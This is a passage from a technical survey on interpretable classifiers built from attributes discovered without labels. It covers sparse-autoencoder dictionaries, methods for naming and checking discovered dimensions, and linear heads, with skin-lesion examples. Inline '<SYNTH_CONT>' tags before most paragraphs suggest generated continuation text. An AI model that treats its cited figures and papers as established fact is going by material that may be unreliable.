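| CDM | 79.3% | 52.6% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |

The bottleneck costs at most one percentage point here. With the smaller CLIP model, the largest loss was 2.8 points, on CIFAR-100.

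These accuracies are impressive for a bottleneck, but they say little about whether the entries are real attributes. If the SAE reconstructs $x$ well, the score that a linear classifier with weights $w$ gives to $x$ is approximately

$$w \cdot x \;\approx\; w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

The right-hand side is a linear head on the SAE's strengths, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on entry $i$. So if a dictionary reconstructs the vectors accurately, a linear head on its strengths can be about as accurate as the ordinary classifier, even if no one can interpret the entries.

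Other kinds of dictionary do well too. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) describes several discovery methods as ways to approximate a table of activations $A$ by $UC^{\top}$, where $C$ holds the dictionary and $U$ the strengths. In *k*-means clustering, each input uses exactly one dictionary entry. In PCA, the dictionary vectors are perpendicular. In non-negative matrix factorisation, neither $U$ nor $C$ has negative numbers, and in an SAE only a few strengths are above zero. Schrodi and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation and reached 79.0% on ImageNet, compared with 80.9% for the original network.

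Rao and colleagues tested whether the entries are meaningful by showing 22 people the images that most strongly activated 15 SAE entries and 9 of CLIP's raw dimensions. Participants found the SAE entries more consistent and better named. But they gave poor ratings to entries whose vectors were far from any word, which suggests that some entries have no clear meaning. The study also covered only 15 of the 8,192 entries, a very small sample.

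A second test used SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs with 102 human-labelled attributes. Of the attributes that either the SAE or the human labels assigned to an image, Rao and colleagues found that both assigned 18.3% on average. Comparing the image with each attribute's name in CLIP gave 22.0%. So the SAE was slightly worse than CLIP at detecting attributes that someone can already list.

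The most practical demonstration used Waterbirds-100, where every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. Rao and colleagues kept only five entries per class. The landbird entries were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and the unhelpful "clic", and the waterbird entries were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Readers can see from this list that the classifier partly relies on the background.

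They then deleted the five entries that don't name birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water and from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land, and fell by less than two points on the combinations seen in training. Deleting the bird entries instead cut overall accuracy from 82.8% to 60.8%. The names were good enough to guide a useful correction, although the classifier still got nearly 29% of waterbirds on land wrong. Some background information may remain in entries such as "gull".

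Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE inherits CLIP's shortcuts. An entry named "plane" contributed to recognising an airport terminal because terminals and planes often appear together. They also found few fine-grained attributes, such as the parts of a bird's body. Both problems would matter for lesions, where the useful signs are small and often occur together.

### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

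A larger dictionary has room for finer attributes, but it also gives training more ways to save on active entries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three ways in which this distorts the attributes:

- *Splitting* replaces a general attribute with several specific ones. An entry for punctuation marks may break up into separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks.
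- *Absorption* leaves a hole in a general attribute. In a small model trained on children's stories, an entry for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger SAE had an entry for that name.
- *Composition* merges attributes that appear together, so "red" and "triangle" become "red triangle".

As with the striped and pink image, activating one combined entry is sparser than activating two separate ones. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier result that when the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the entries in the larger SAE represent something new. The rest are variations on entries in the smaller one.

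Absorption is particularly bad for a readable classifier. Suppose a head uses the "female words" entry. That entry is zero for a story about Lily, so a reader would conclude that the story has no female words, when that information has moved to an entry called "Lily". The head can still predict correctly by also giving "Lily" a weight, so the error doesn't show up in its accuracy.

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy, the *Matryoshka SAE*, is named after Russian nesting dolls. It has a series of cut-off points in the dictionary, and training requires a good reconstruction from the entries before each one:

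$$\sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

The cut-offs in the main experiment were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 entries must therefore reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own. If one of them responded to every female word except "Lily", the smallest reconstruction would be wrong for "Lily", because the specialised entry comes later in the list and is left out. General attributes therefore tend not to develop such exceptions, and later entries add detail.

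They tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, by checking which entries identify a word's first letter. These results are for SAEs with an average of 40 active entries per token (a word or piece of a word):

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

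Losing two points of explained variance seems acceptable for this improvement, although training also took about 50% longer. The improvement is easy to measure on first letters, where the right answer is obvious, but harder to measure on attributes that nobody has defined. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not completely remove these faults.

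Zaigrajew and colleagues developed a related method for CLIP that nests the number of active entries instead of the dictionary. During training, the SAE reconstructs each vector from its 64 strongest entries, then from 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. After training, it can use as many entries as needed.

This gives very accurate reconstructions, but the code still has many active entries. In the sparser of the two main versions, about 83% of the 6,144 entries are zero for a typical image, which leaves around 1,050 active, more than the 768 numbers in CLIP's original vector. No one could read an explanation with that many terms, so the classifier's head would have to discard most of them.

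Few of these entries had a clear name, either. Zaigrajew and colleagues required an entry's vector to be close to the vector for some word and at least twice as close to it as to the next best word. They also allowed each word to name only one entry. Only 140 of the 6,144 entries met all three conditions. They caution that this count underestimates what the SAE learned, because the vocabulary includes near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". An entry that perfectly tracked the colour blue could fail the second condition because its vector was almost as close to "blau" as to "blue".

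### Dictionaries for parts of an image

Discover-then-Name describes a whole image at once, so you can't tell from the strength of "corrosion" where the rust is. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, train a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's vectors for small patches of an image. These vectors are noisy, so CFM first averages each one with those of patches that have similar DINO features. The dictionary has 8,192 entries, with an average of 12 active per patch. Mapping an entry's strength across the patches shows which part of the image activated it.

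Patches also make it possible to find relations between attributes. If "turtle" is active on nearly every patch where "leatherback turtle" is, the method makes "turtle" the parent. With whole images, "field" could become the parent of "cow" just because cows often stand in fields.

These relations help with naming. In a nested dictionary, a later entry may contain only what distinguishes a leatherback from other turtles, and no ordinary word has that meaning. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parent's vector to the child's before looking for the closest word.

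On the ViT-B/16 model from the table above, CFM reached 78.9% on ImageNet and 55.4% on Places365, so localising the attributes made little difference to accuracy. Wittenmayer and colleagues ran a much larger user study than the one for Discover-then-Name, with five raters for each of about 1,000 entries. Raters judged more than half of the entries mostly or completely consistent, which still leaves many that a person reading an explanation would struggle to interpret.

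Making the dictionary larger didn't help with this. As it grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 entries, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.2% to 78.6%, but an automatic measure of how consistently each entry picks out similar image regions fell from 0.488 to 0.418. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues found that SAE attributes were more coherent than those of other unsupervised bottlenecks, which suggests that SAEs are a good choice among discovery methods. But a head that connects 8,192 entries to 1,000 classes has 8.2 million possible weights, so *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small set of entries for each task.

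### Language and diffusion models

A language model computes an activation vector for every token, so each SAE entry has a strength at every position in a text. To classify a whole document, one can average each entry's strength over all the tokens and fit a classifier to the averages.

Bussmann and colleagues used this approach on biased data similar to Waterbirds. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts in which profession and gender went together; for example, every nurse was a woman. They then switched off the entries that encoded gender. Matryoshka SAEs improved accuracy on unbiased data more than the six other designs they tested. This suggests that the nested dictionaries kept gender more separate from profession.

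SAEs also work on models of DNA. The developers of Evo 2, a language model trained on genomes, found an SAE entry that responds to prophages, which are viral sequences embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested that entry on other genomes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the entry, which was learned without labels, scored 0.636 on average, close to the 0.680 of a neural network trained with labels on Evo 2's activations. But while its signal was clean in some genomes, in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. The label "prophage", accurate where the developers found the entry, was therefore less reliable on other genomes.

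In 2024, Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image diffusion model. Such activations are awkward inputs for a classifier because they depend on the denoising step as well as the image. To score a real photograph, one would have to choose how much noise to add and then check that an entry means the same thing at that noise level as it did in the examples used to name it.

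Generative models allow something like a traversal, which CLIP alone doesn't. Wittenmayer and colleagues connected CFM to a language model that writes captions. When they removed the "cake" entry, the caption no longer mentioned the cake but still mentioned the drink. Removing "drink" did the reverse.

### Selecting features that predict a target

*HypotheSAEs* uses an SAE to suggest explanations for an outcome, such as why some headlines attract more clicks. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe three steps:

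1. Train an SAE on *text embeddings*, vectors that each summarise a whole text. This step doesn't use the outcome.
2. Select the entries that best predict the outcome. One option is LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate each selected entry alongside texts that don't activate it at all, and ask it to describe the difference.

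Each description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", is a hypothesis about what predicts clicks. Anyone can test it without the SAE by marking the new headlines that fit and checking whether those marks predict clicks. This is an advantage over a bottleneck whose scores only the model can compute, because a description that misnames a feature should fail the test.

On synthetic data, where the correct hypotheses are known, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an improvement of at least 0.06 in F1. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method finds more of the correct hypotheses and proposes fewer wrong ones. Movva and colleagues also report new findings on real data about partisan differences in US congressional speeches and engagement with online headlines.

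An entry can predict the outcome only because it correlates with another variable, such as topic. If celebrity stories get more clicks and also mention shock more often, "shocked" may predict clicks only because it indicates a celebrity story. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets the researcher name such variables, and the second step then selects entries that predict the outcome after accounting for them. The method can't control for variables the researcher doesn't name.

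Similar methods can describe AI systems. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different language models and finds differences such as a tendency to format answers as tables and garbled special characters. Few people would have listed garbled characters as an attribute in advance. SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), relates SAE entries to an existing classifier's predictions and errors, so a user can look for the kinds of text the classifier gets wrong.

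### Agreement between runs

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, a result that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. This is a serious problem for explanations. If two dictionaries both reconstruct CLIP's vectors well, heads trained on them can make nearly the same predictions, for the reason given above, but the explanations can give different attributes as the cause of a decision. A user could not choose between the dictionaries by comparing accuracy.

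One precaution is to train several SAEs and use only the entries that have a close match in most of the other SAEs. As with VAEs, though, runs that agree can still share a fault, since the training objective favours merging "red" with "triangle" in every run. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes sparse coding to discover attributes more consistently. Sparse coding finds the best strengths for each input by optimisation, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates them in a single step.

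In *Position*, a 2025 paper on what SAEs are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge a series of negative results but argue that these mostly concern attributes people already know. An SAE may be poor at detecting or controlling known attributes and still be good at finding unknown ones. The SUNAttributes result fits this view, and so does Koh and colleagues' advice to train directly on the attributes practitioners use. For a lesion classifier, that would mean labelling the ABCD signs where possible and using an SAE to look for other signs.

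## Naming the discovered dimensions and checking the names

A dimension found without labels has no name at first. It might be the sixth number in a lesion code or entry 2,417 in a dictionary, and a person or another model has to guess what it measures. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) call such a name "only a hypothesis" in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. If the name is just a label on an existing dimension, a wrong name doesn't affect accuracy, because the classifier head uses only the dimension's value. Training therefore never corrects a bad name, and someone has to check it separately.

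### Ways of finding a name

With only ten dimensions, the easiest method is for a person to inspect each one, either by running traversals, as the AIX360 developers did for lesions, or by examining the images that score highest on it. But those images usually have several things in common. Ten photographs of birds with yellow heads may also share a pose and a leafy background. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* that the top images don't show which feature the dimension responds to. Inspection also becomes slow with thousands of dimensions.

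If a small set of images with attribute labels exists, one can compare the dimension with each label and name it after the best match. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods. The earliest, Network Dissection, uses images with labels for every pixel and picks the label whose region best overlaps the region that activates the dimension. Later methods allow combinations such as "cat OR dog", or weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". None of them can find an attribute that the labels leave out. If the labels covered only the four ABCD signs, a dimension that captured an unfamiliar sign of melanoma would be named after whichever of the four matched it best.

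Matching a dimension's vector to the nearest text embedding, as Rao and colleagues do, needs no labelled images and very little computation. However, it always returns a word, even when none is close. When De Santis and colleagues applied Rao's method to a photograph of a great grey shrike, the attributes that contributed most were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". For one melanoma, they were "magnesium" and "ted", although the classifier's diagnosis was correct.

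A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can write a longer description of the top examples. De Santis and colleagues paid about two cents per name. The choice of examples matters a lot. They showed GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a dimension and ten that don't, five of which were the closest matches to the activating images. They also highlighted the regions behind each activation. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), adding such highlights typically raised a name's score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But highlighting can also mislead the model. Some of the names for harmless moles mention skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 read too much into slight visual artefacts of the highlighting.

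The most expensive option is an agent that tests its own guesses. Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced one called MAIA in 2024, and Stammer and colleagues use an open-source version. The agent starts with a summary of the top images and can then write code to generate or edit images and measure how the activation changes. Its instructions list colour, shape, texture, part versus whole, and background as things to test separately. For example, if recolouring a red bird blue switches the dimension off, but replacing the bird with a red car doesn't, the dimension responds to red.

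The instructions also let the agent skip the experiments if the top images seem decisive, and its names can still be wrong. It called one dimension "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activate it more plausibly show a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name. Their method makes this easier by selecting attributes before naming them, which left 34 attributes for a set of ten everyday objects, but 447 for skin lesions, which is still a lot to review.

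Experiments on generated images depend on the quality of those images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, an agent that evaluates its own conclusions and revises them. It outperformed agents without this step, but the assumptions of its underlying language model can lead to confirmation bias, and poor images can limit it on rare attributes. For example, an agent whose image generator can't draw ragged borders would learn little about a dimension that measures them.

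Comparing an agent's conclusions with published analyses of the same model is an unreliable way to evaluate the agent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may have memorised those analyses, and that the analyses can be subjective or incomplete.

### Scoring a name

A good name should let someone who has never seen the dimension predict when it will be active. The usual test is to give a second model the name and some new inputs, ask it which inputs should activate the dimension, and compare its answers with the real activations.

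Suppose that out of 10,000 images, 1,000 contain something red, 1,000 contain a bird, and 100 contain a red bird. One dimension responds to anything red, but most strongly to red birds, so its top examples are all red birds and "red bird" looks like a perfect name. Another dimension responds only to red birds, and someone names it "bird", which also fits all its top examples.

*Precision* is the share of images fitting the name that activate the dimension. *Recall* is the share of activating images that fit the name.

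| The dimension responds to | Name | Top examples that fit | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything red | "red bird" | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Only red birds | "bird" | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.30 |

The last column treats both the name and the activation as present or absent in each image. The first name is too narrow, and the second is too broad. A classifier that used the first dimension would give a fire engine a high score for "red bird". With the second, a reader would wonder why a photograph of a blackbird scored zero for "bird".

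Most user studies ask people whether a name fits the examples that activate a dimension most strongly, and both names here would pass that test. Oikarinen and colleagues object that the test measures only recall and ignores weaker activations, where "red bird" fails.

Even a test on new images can miss these errors. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* describes a simple version, in which a model writes a name from up to five top examples, then applies it to held-out positives and random negatives. The name is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. "Red bird" scores 1.0 if the held-out positives are also strong activations, but about 0.18 if they come from all the images that activate the dimension. "Bird" would score about 0.96 with equal numbers of positives and negatives, because only about one in eleven random negatives contains a bird. A fair test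 should therefore include weak activations and near misses, such as red cars and blue birds.

Generating images from the name can also fail to catch a wrong name. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes generating inputs that match a name and measuring whether they activate the dimension. This would show that "bird" is wrong, because most generated birds wouldn't be red. But every generated red bird would activate the first dimension and so appear to confirm its name.

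Stammer and colleagues tested names for attributes discovered in text. A language model described each attribute from its top documents, then used the description to rate ten documents that strongly activate the attribute and ten that activate it weakly or not at all. The average correlation between ratings and activations was 0.47 on news articles and 0.53 on medical abstracts. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the activations, so these names leave a lot out. When the attributes came from a smaller language model, the averages fell to 0.09 and 0.15, so the names barely predicted the activations.

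Oikarinen and colleagues instead use human judgements to estimate the correlation over a whole dataset. Having three people judge every image for one name would cost about $600, so they sample more heavily from images that strongly activate the dimension and that an image–text model rates as fitting the name. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

They also had to deal with careless crowdworkers, who were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, one worker judging all 10,000 images in the example would correctly mark about 87 of the 100 red birds, but would also wrongly mark about 1,290 other images. A majority vote is also unreliable when an attribute is rare. If only 1% of images have the attribute and two of three workers say it is present, the probability that they are right is about 6% by Bayes' rule. If all three say it is present, the probability is about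 75%. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

They used this procedure to compare naming methods on two vision models. Linear Explanations, which produces weighted sums of labels, performed best overall, beating recent methods based on language models. Fluent descriptions are evidently not always more accurate, though they are easier to read than a weighted sum of ten labels.

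### Rebuilding an attribute from its name

Most of the methods above name a dimension and keep using it. Two recent methods use the dimension only to suggest a name, then build a new attribute score from that name.

One is PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations*. It has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and collect the 20 images that most strongly activate each entry.
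2. Have one language model describe each image without naming its class, and another propose ten names for what the descriptions have in common.
3. Have the second model rate each name from 1 to 10. High ratings go to visible features that help to distinguish the classes, and low ones to shortcuts such as the background. Keep only names that score above 6.
4. Choose a set of names whose CLIP text vectors together reconstruct the image vectors as closely as possible.

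To score a new image, the method approximates its vector as a weighted sum of these text vectors and uses the weights as the attribute scores. A linear head then predicts the class.

Across 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's vectors. As with SAE bottlenecks, this mainly shows that the attributes reconstruct CLIP's vectors well, not that the names are right. The settings allow at least 650 names to contribute to each image, nearly as many as the 768 numbers in its vector.

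The better evidence for the names comes from a study in which 39 volunteers rated whether the attributes in explanations of correct predictions were visible, described the image, and had a clear causal link to the class. PCBM-ReD did better overall than both attributes that a language model had listed from class names and a version without the rating step. It did worse on food, probably because the model had trouble describing a dish without naming it. The volunteers were judging whether explanations looked sensible, so the study can't show whether the named features caused the predictions.

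Accuracy was also lower on skin lesions, at 81.4% against 83.2% for the linear classifier. The paper suggests that general-purpose models lack the terminology to describe lesions. In its examples, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" is a leading reason both for diagnosing a basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, and for diagnosing a harmless mole.

De Santis and colleagues' method, M-CBM, starts from an image classifier that has already learned the classes, so its attributes aren't independent of the diagnoses, unlike the lesion VAEs'. It extracts candidate attributes with an SAE and asks GPT-4.1 to name them without using class names. GPT-4.1 then marks each attribute as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and a new layer learns to predict those marks. The marking costs about 14 cents per attribute, and the whole process costs roughly $12 for the 73 lesion attributes.

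The comparison below limits every explanation to the same length. On average, five attributes account for at least 95% of the total contributions to a class score.

| Images | M-CBM attributes | Original classifier | M-CBM | Discover-then-Name (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 48.1% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 60.2% |

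M-CBM gives the best short explanations here, but it has the advantage of using a network trained on each dataset, while Discover-then-Name uses general-purpose CLIP vectors.

Rebuilding the attribute helps only if the marks are right. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's marks with human labels for 293 bird attributes and found that they agreed 69.5% of the time. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels.

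GPT-4.1 also sees 25 reference images of each attribute. The researchers replaced five of these with images that lacked the attribute but showed a different one. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the original attribute as present in 23.2% of new images that showed only the different one, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images without the original attribute, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that GPT-4.1 relies mostly on the attribute's name when marking images. If the original dimension responds to anything red but is named "red bird", M-CBM will tend to build a detector for red birds. The name describes this detector more accurately than it described the original dimension, but the classifier no longer uses the attribute that the SAE found.

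A name can also come close to restating the class. For one melanoma, the largest contribution (5.0 out of a total of about 7.5) came from an attribute whose name includes irregular dark blotches, asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation. The attribute combines three of the four ABCD signs in a single score. A dermatologist would agree that these are signs of melanoma, but couldn't tell from the explanation whether this lesion's border or its colour mattered more.

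### Showing an attribute by changing it

Parekh and colleagues' method, VisCoIN, lets people see what an attribute does before they name it. It uses a trained classifier and a trained GAN without changing either. A small network computes attribute scores from the classifier's internal activations, and a linear head uses the scores to reproduce the classifier's predictions. Another network, the *concept translator*, converts the same scores into a latent code from which the GAN rebuilds the input photograph.

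Since the picture now depends on the scores, a person can multiply just one score by up to about four and compare the pictures before and after. For the bronzed cowbird, raising one score enlarged the bird's red eye, so the researchers named that attribute "red-eye". Much larger increases make the pictures unreliable.

| | Faces (young or old) | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 64 | 256 | 256 |
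| Accuracy, original classifier | 87.7% | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy, VisCoIN | 87.7% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| Consistency of changes | 85.5% | 85.0% | 82.7% |

To measure consistency, Parekh and colleagues generated pairs of pictures, with an attribute set to zero in one and to twice its normal maximum in the other. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart, then tested it on new pairs, where guessing would score 50%. High scores mean that an attribute changes different pictures in a similar way.

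But a consistent change can still involve several features. One attribute in the face model, which the researchers named "eye squint", also adds a beard. This attribute matters for predicting that a person is old, and someone who knew only its name wouldn't suspect that beards were involved. We can't tell from the pictures alone whether the attribute itself mixes the two features or whether the translator and GAN add the beard, since the GAN may have learned that squinting and beards often occur together.

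### Missing names and misleading names

Keeping only attributes that are easy to name can remove information the classifier needs. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, the names became more generic, and merging near-duplicates left 1,768 ImageNet attributes instead of 2,648. Accuracy with five attributes per decision fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. Poorer marking of attributes probably explains part of the drop.

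Useful attributes may also have no established name. De Santis and colleagues mention work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A filter that kept only concepts a language model can already describe might have discarded them. In medicine, the same filter would favour signs doctors already know, although finding unfamiliar ones is a main reason for searching without labels.

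Filtering out names for backgrounds can also hide a shortcut that those names would reveal. In ISIC, a large public collection of lesion photographs, coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trains a vision-language model to write descriptions that match one unlabelled image better than others. The resulting attributes included the patches and identified the photographs containing them with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. Removing these photographs and retraining the classifier cut the patch-induced error rate on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%. That is still very high, but a filter that deleted "coloured patch" as irrelevant background would have prevented this correction.

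A more plausible name could have hidden the problem. Suppose a dimension responds to the patches. Its top examples are nearly all benign moles, so a person or a language model might name it "pale, evenly coloured mole". The name fits the examples, and a dermatologist would expect such a mole to be harmless. Checking more photographs from the same collection might not help, because the patches occur with benign moles throughout it. A better test is to paste a patch beside a melanoma and see whether the dimension's score rises. Stammer and colleagues add that even a correct name doesn't show that the classifier has a good reason to use the attribute.

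It is sometimes better to leave a dimension unnamed. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* notes that some units may have no well-defined function, and that even their highest activations may be close to average. They still have top examples, and a language model asked to describe those examples will usually find something to say. The following are reasonable grounds for withholding a name:

- The name predicts activations on new images no better than a name borrowed from another dimension.
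- Different sets of examples, including weak activations, lead to unrelated names.
- Editing the named feature doesn't change the score, or editing something else changes it just as much.

If a dimension responds to two recognisable features, a compound name such as "squint or beard" is more accurate than naming only one. If it responds to no recognisable feature but improves the predictions, the explanation can list it by number, with its contribution and a range of example images. A doctor who sees that "dimension 6, unnamed" contributed a third of a melanoma score at least knows how much of the score is unexplained.

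## Building the classifier on the discovered attributes

Once the attributes have scores and names, the next step is to fit the classifier head. The simplest choice is a logistic regression, whose predictions a reader can check with a calculator.

### From scores to a prediction

Suppose a head for melanoma uses three attributes. A lesion scores 0.8 for diameter, 0.1 for symmetry and 0.6 for raggedness of the border, and the head's weights for these are 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5. Training also sets a constant, the *bias*, which here is −1. The lesion's total is then

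$$2.0 \times 0.8 \;-\; 1.5 \times 0.1 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.6 \;-\; 1 \;=\; 0.75.$$

This total is a *logit*, and the logistic function converts it to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.75})$, or 0.68. Diameter contributed 1.6 points, border 0.3 and symmetry −0.15. Setting the diameter score to 0 lowers the logit to −0.85 and the probability to 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.5, this diagnosis therefore depends on diameter.

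Points are easier to compare between lesions than probabilities are. Removing the same 1.6 points from a logit of 5 would lower the probability only from 0.99 to 0.97.

The meaning of a zero score depends on the model that produced it. In an SAE, zero means the attribute is absent. In a VAE, it is roughly the average for the dataset, so the calculation above shows what the head would predict for a lesion of average diameter. Weights also depend on the units of the scores. If the diameter scores were ten times larger, a weight of 0.2 would give the same predictions, so a small weight doesn't necessarily mean the attribute is unimportant. Stammer and colleagues deal with this by dividing each SAE strength by a fixed percentile of its training values before they fit the head.

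With more than two classes, the head computes a logit for each class and picks the highest. This makes a list of contributions easy to misread, as an example from Schrodi and colleagues shows. Their classifier mistook an electric ray for a stingray, with logits of 1.65 and 1.97. These are three of the attributes involved:

| Attribute | Points for electric ray | Points for stingray | Difference |
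|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted ray skin | 0.62 | −0.93 | 1.6 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 0.89 | 1.67 | −0.8 |
| Blue or green dots | 0.59 | 1.77 | −1.2 |

To explain why the classifier chose one class over another, one has to compare the two columns. The blue or green dots add points to "electric ray" but three times as many to "stingray", so they count against "electric ray". An explanation of the electric ray score alone would still list them as a reason for that answer.

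### Design choices

**Frozen or jointly trained attributes.** If the attribute extractor stays frozen while the head trains, the head can't change what the scores measure, so an attribute name someone has checked remains valid for the next task. But the head also can't recover anything the extractor missed. For skin lesions, Stammer and colleagues first used an SAE trained on ordinary web images, and their classifier's accuracy was 12.4 percentage points below that of an unrestricted network. Fine-tuning the SAE to preserve that network's predictions cut the gap to 2.2 points. But that network was trained on diagnoses, so the diagnoses now influenced the attributes too.

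**Continuous or binary scores.** Binary scores are easier to correct, because a doctor can more easily say whether a border is ragged than whether its raggedness is 0.6. They also leave less room for leakage. But they discard information, so the classifier usually needs more attributes. When Stammer and colleagues switched from continuous to binary scores, the number of attributes rose from 34 to 90 for ten kinds of everyday object and from 166 to 335 for 102 kinds of flower. Accuracy on lesions fell by a further 2.4 points relative to the unrestricted network. But on dog breeds, the binary version was about two points more accurate, with 89 attributes instead of 37.

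**Linear or tree-shaped head.** A linear head can't represent some simple rules. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, include a task in which an image of a shape is positive if the shape is a heart or is large, but not both. With yes-or-no scores, weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$, a linear head would need

$$b < 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0.$$

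Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b$. This is positive because $b$ is negative, which contradicts the last condition. A decision tree represents the rule with two tests, whether the shape is a heart and whether it is large. Trees also suit attributes with a natural threshold, such as a diameter above 6 mm. However, a tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 endpoints, and a tiny change in a score near a threshold can send an image down a different branch.

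Rotating a lesion code so that each dimension mixes several attributes doesn't affect a linear head's accuracy, but a tree may then need many splits to approximate a boundary that took only one before. A tree that needs far more splits than expected may therefore have mixed inputs.

**The number of attributes.** A penalty that sets most of the head's weights to zero can leave each class with few attributes while the classes together still use nearly all of them. Schrodi and colleagues found that in Label-free CBM, an average of 4,238 of the 4,521 attributes affected the scores for an ImageNet photograph.

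If the attributes don't contain enough information, a designer can add a side channel, a second network that adds points to the logit. If it adds 1.2 points in the melanoma example, the logit becomes 1.95 and the probability 0.88. The contributions of diameter, border and symmetry haven't changed, but a large part of the score now comes from a network that nobody can interpret. An accurate explanation would list the 1.2 points as "other". Some methods use a side channel only during construction. Stammer and colleagues mention one for text, CT-CBM, that keeps adding discovered attributes until the side channel levels off.

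### Classifiers built on VAE codes

The AIX360 lesion notebook, *Tutorial*, is the simplest example of the VAE route. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, go further with a method called CLAP, which trains a VAE and a linear head together. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *CoLiDR*, add a layer that groups a VAE's dimensions into larger attributes. Only the first of these learns its attributes without any labels:

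| Method | Labels for attributes | Labels for classes |
|---|---|---|
| AIX360 notebook | None | Used after training, to compare diagnoses |
| CLAP | None | Used to train the VAE and the head |
| CoLiDR | Required for every attribute that the head uses | Used to train the VAE and the head |

After training a DIP-VAE, the notebook's developers calculate the mean and standard deviation of the code's ten numbers for each of seven diagnoses. They also decode the average code for each diagnosis into a picture of a representative lesion, but they don't fit a classifier. *Calibrating Healthcare AI* (2020) plots the same kind of comparison for 10,015 lesion images, as part of an attempt to build a reliable and interpretable classifier.

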